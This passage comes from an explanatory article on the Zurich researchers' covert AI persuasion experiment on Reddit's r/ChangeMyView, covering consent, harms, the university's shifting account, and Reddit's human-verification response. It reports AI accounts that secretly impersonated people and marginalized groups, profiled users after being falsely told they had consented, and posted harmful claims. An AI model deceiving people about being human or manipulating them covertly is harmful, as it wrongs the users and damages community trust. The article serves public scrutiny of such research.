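The newer models' effects faded as well. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Around four and a half months later,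 neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

The Zurich researchers had a point about paid participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a typical 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. But the Zurich team also told CMV users that it needed people who were unaware of attempts to persuade them, and CMV was a strange place to find them. Its original posters know that everyone who replies directly is trying to change their mind, though they didn't know that some of the replies came from an AI.

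## Was the experiment ethical, and how did the university respond?

CMV users had invited strangers to argue with them, but nobody had asked them to take part in research. Almost every scholar who commented publicly thought the experiment was unethical, and they had the better argument on most points. The researchers had a stronger case when they argued that earlier studies with paid participants were not enough.

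The University of Zurich's ethics committee first defended publishing the results, but the university then announced that the researchers had decided not to publish them. The university later told a reporter that none of its researchers had been working on the experiment while it ran.

### What the moderators asked for

The CMV Mod Team made five specific requests in its complaint to the university, and got part of what it wanted.

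| Request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Advise against publication and try to prevent it | The ethics committee refused, but the researchers later decided not to publish |
| Review how the study won approval | The university promised to examine its review process |
| Apologise publicly to CMV users | The researchers apologised, but the university's statements to the press contained no apology |
| Oversee AI experiments on people more strictly | The ethics committee promised stricter review |
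| Require moderators' permission for studies that interact with users | The ethics committee promised to "coordinate" with online communities |

The last promise falls short of the request, since a researcher can coordinate with moderators without giving them a veto.

The moderators asked for a review partly because the researchers had told them that the university allowed group applications. These could cover several studies before the researchers had settled the details of each one, which the moderators thought was open to abuse.

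They also accused the researchers of changing the study after the ethics review. They said the committee had authorized "values based arguments", and that the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" during the experiment without consulting it again. The university's description of the project gives this some support. The university said the project was about using AI to reduce polarization in "value-based political discourse", which doesn't seem to cover guessing a person's age and city from their old posts.

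But the moderators may have the timing wrong. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes personalization as one of the conditions throughout the experiment. If so, the researchers made the switch before the first comment, sometime between April and November 2024, and had plenty of time to go back to the committee.

### Consent

The researchers had told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. In a fuller explanation to CMV users, which Ho quotes, they wrote that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they don't know anyone is trying to persuade them, and that malicious actors would give no warning.

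Ethicists accept deception in some research. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify it, although she described informed consent as a cornerstone of ethical research. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites a compromise described by Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation in Ireland. Researchers tell people they are in a study but disguise its subject, for example by saying it is about news consumption in general, and explain the real purpose afterwards. The Zurich team did not tell Reddit users they were in a study.

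Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, compare such experiments with medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Their summary of the Zurich case is unreliable. It says the comments went up over one month in 404 threads, when the accounts posted for four months in about 1,500 threads. But they also list the four conditions under which US rules let an ethics board waive consent, which make a useful test:

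- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- Participants receive more information afterwards, where appropriate.

These rules did not bind a Swiss university. The experiment comes closest to meeting the last condition, because the researchers planned to disclose it and asked the moderators to let them debrief the forum, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025).

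The researchers were only partly justified in treating disclosure as impracticable. Telling each original poster that an AI was replying would have defeated the experiment's purpose, but telling the moderators or Reddit would not have. The moderators say they would have refused permission, but expecting a refusal did not justify failing to ask.

A commenter on Retraction Watch's first story suggested that the researchers could have asked CMV members in general terms, without revealing the experiment, whether they would accept deceptive, rule-breaking posts for research. The commenter suspected that most would have said no.

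The condition about rights is harder to meet, because the researchers used an LLM to profile people after falsely telling it that those people had consented. Coleman's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* quotes Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals, who said that deception can be acceptable in research but doubted that it was reasonable here. He found it ironic that the researchers had needed to lie to an LLM about consent, and asked, "Do chatbots have better ethics than universities?"

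### Harm to individuals

The ethics committee told the moderators that the risks, including trauma, were minimal, and passed on the researchers' view that the bot "did little harm". The researchers also told CMV users that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. That is hard to believe, because The Atlantic describes a comment that said there was some merit in the theory that a controlled demolition was behind 9/11, and The Decoder reported one that proposed killing people born with severe disabilities.

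Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, wrote that manipulating people through deception and without consent is not "low risk". She took the reaction to the moderators' notice as evidence that the experiment had done harm. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he felt violated. He had left most other social media because it was toxic, and had valued CMV as a "safe human place".

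The researchers had always intended to tell the forum about the study, so they should have counted people's reactions to the news among its risks. That applies even if this distress came from the announcement and not from the comments, as a defender of the study could argue.

The researchers also did not describe any steps to protect vulnerable people. The filter at the start of their pipeline checked only whether a post required recent knowledge. The age bands in the profiling instructions began at 18, so the LLM could not have recorded that an original poster was a minor.

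Several scholars told The Atlantic that the experiment was worse than Facebook's emotional contagion study. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed what users saw in their News Feeds to test whether more or less positive posts would affect what they wrote. Fiesler said the Reddit experiment "felt a lot more personal". The article's title quotes Amy Bruckman, who teaches at the Georgia Institute of Technology and has studied online communities for more than two decades. She added "no contest". The comparison is fair in at least one respect, because the Zurich researchers lied to people about who was talking to them, while Facebook selected among posts from users' real friends.

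### Harm to the forum and to other researchers

Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more worried about CMV as a whole. She asked whether users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Another reader replied under the Retraction Watch story that this trust had been misplaced to begin with.

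The researchers defended the experiment by saying that their comments made up a negligible share of the forum's traffic. But the damage to trust doesn't depend much on the number of fake comments, because someone who learns that one survivor's story was invented has reason to doubt the next one, which may be true.

Dominique Sprumont, president of the research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the researchers had not only deceived people but also wilfully broken the rules on which a community had built its trust. He also considered the science "more than dubious" and said, "Bad science is bad ethics." He meant that a study can justify imposing on people only if it is able to answer its question. By that standard, the personalized condition is the hardest to defend, because it intruded the most on people's privacy and had too few comments to detect a modest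 benefit.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends the right to study technology's effects on society, also had "no question" that the experiment was unethical. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), it said the people wronged included other researchers and the marginalized groups that the AI had impersonated. It was concerned for researchers partly because, after earlier scandals, companies had cited unethical research as a reason to restrict outside studies while continuing to experiment on their own users. The Coalition called for extra vigilance from ethics boards, journal editors and peer reviewers. It also wanted regulators and companies to make experiments on the public more transparent, whoever runs them.

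### Did the test have to be secret?

The researchers' claim that their work was socially important is easy to accept. They warned that malicious actors could use AI accounts to sway public opinion or interfere in elections, and urged platforms to build better defences. Even MacGregor thought they were right about the dangers of AI and probably meant well.

The experiment may have helped Reddit improve its defences a little. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had refined its automated detection as a result. But researchers who wanted to test those defences could have sought the company's agreement.

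The moderators argued that existing research, including OpenAI's offline test, had made the experiment unnecessary. Christian Tarsney, a research fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding matched laboratory results, and the magazine used this to argue that scientists don't have to break ethical norms to study the threat. But without some kind of field test, nobody would know whether those results hold outside the laboratory, which weakens the objection.

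A later experiment suggests that the researchers were right to worry about this. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

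Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single openly persuasive conversation. On a policy question with two possible answers, those effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

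Kalla hid the chatbot's purpose but didn't put invented people into an existing community. However, this design can't show how people respond to an AI posing as a person, which is what the Zurich team wanted to know.

Other researchers have run less intrusive experiments on Reddit. From April 2025 to January 2026, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave small awards to users from two accounts, one that looked human and one that introduced itself as a bot. The researchers did not ask recipients for consent, and the human-looking account was mildly deceptive. But they had ethics approval, avoided sensitive topics, and sent short compliments or told people they had won a lottery. The awards did not make people more active, and lottery awards from the bot seemed to make them less active.

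*Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes another approach, in which the accounts' profiles identified them as research bots but their individual posts did not. The authors acknowledged that some users may not have realised they were part of a study.

Neither design would have answered the Zurich team's question, because a labelled bot can't show how persuasive an unlabelled one is. Some questions about covert AI may be impossible to test with full disclosure. The medical standards that Sen and colleagues discuss could guide such cases. They require researchers to show that no other method would work, document their failed attempts to use one, and involve the public in proportion to the risk. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may also need to ban impersonation in forums meant for debate, because individual consent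 alone doesn't protect a community.

### Should the researchers have published?

Few if any named scholars publicly defended the experiment itself, but the university's ethics committee supported publication. It told the moderators that the project "yields important insights" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators replied that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to do the same. They considered losing the paper a reasonable consequence for the researchers, and said that even a well-designed study conducted this way would have been unethical.

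The moderators' argument about incentives is good, but the decision not to publish had a drawback. The Atlantic regretted that probably nobody would ever be able to assess the results fully. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft online, so the draft's claims about AI persuasion kept circulating without the details needed to check them.

### What the ethics committee had approved

The researchers claimed that the ethics committee had approved the experiment, but the university described the review less favourably. In Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), Rita Ziegler, the university's acting head of media relations, said the committee had reviewed the experiment in April 2024 as one of four studies in a larger project. According to Swissinfo, it was the only one that involved AI bots.

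The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Ziegler said these recommendations were not legally binding. The Atlantic reported that the committee could not reject a study. If so, its approval is weak evidence that it considered the study ethical.

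The researchers told CMV users that the committee had acknowledged prior consent was impractical. That may be true, because the committee's advice to inform participants "as much as possible" left room for judgment. But the committee also advised them to follow the platform's rules in full, and the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules.

The Atlantic also reported that the committee was notified of the study only "last month", which would mean the spring of 2025. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the university told other outlets that this happened in April 2024, and the approval number the researchers sent the moderators, 24.04.01, fits that date.

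### How the university's position changed

The university first responded to the moderators privately. The committee's chair wrote that it had investigated the matter carefully and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The chair also said that the committee had no legal power to prevent publication.

After the story reached the press, the university changed its emphasis. In a statement to 404 Media and other outlets, it said that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. It also promised a detailed investigation and stricter committee review of such studies.

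The researchers may well have made the decision themselves, but they were under pressure. According to The Atlantic, they had refused to withhold the paper or apologise when the moderators first asked. Since then, the story had spread around the world and Reddit had threatened legal action. In a message to Giovanni Spitale, a University of Zurich scholar who opposed the secrecy, one researcher said they were receiving "dozens of death threats".

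The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only after leaving. It said that no University of Zurich researchers or students were involved while the experiment ran, so responsibility lay with the people who ran it.

This account is hard to reconcile with what the university had said before. It had confirmed that it formally warned the principal investigator, and had refused to name "the department where the research took place", which implies that the department was one of its own. The university may have warned somebody who had already left, or the lead researcher and the principal investigator may have been different people. Even if the lead researcher did leave in September, a university employee had conceived the study and taken it to the university's ethics committee. The researchers then cited the committee's review to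 defend their work.

Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner in Zurich, told Swissinfo that her office did not know whether the university or individuals had conducted the research. She had to establish that before deciding whom to investigate. She was concerned that profiling Reddit users might have violated data protection law, but she had not opened a formal investigation.

### The apology and Reddit's response

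The researchers first apologised to the moderators, but only for breaking the rules. They later offered CMV users a "full and deeply felt apology", which Research Live quotes. They promised not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. They still maintained that they had acted in good faith, and wrote that the community's reaction had made them regret "the discomfort that the study may have caused". They apologised for how people felt without conceding that deceiving them had been wrong.

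Reddit's Ben Lee announced the account bans and called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He also announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers, but did not respond when Ho asked what they were. As of December 2026, there is no public record of how the demands ended or what the university's investigation found, and no public sign that Blonski's office opened an inquiry.

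A week after Lee's statement, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced plans to verify that users were human, according to *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify* (Gülen, 2025). Huffman said outside companies would do the checking and Reddit did not want to know people's names. The experiment was probably not the only reason, because Social Media Today quotes him as also citing "evolving regulatory requirements".

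Reddit set out a more detailed policy in March 2026. It introduced a label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways and planned to verify only some users, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks apply in "rare" cases where an account behaves like a bot, and for now use methods such as passkeys and Face ID.

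Face or passkey checks might not have stopped the Zurich experiment. The accounts were only semi-automated, so a researcher could have completed the checks personally whenever Reddit asked. Reddit would have learned that a person was using the account, but not that an AI had written the comments.
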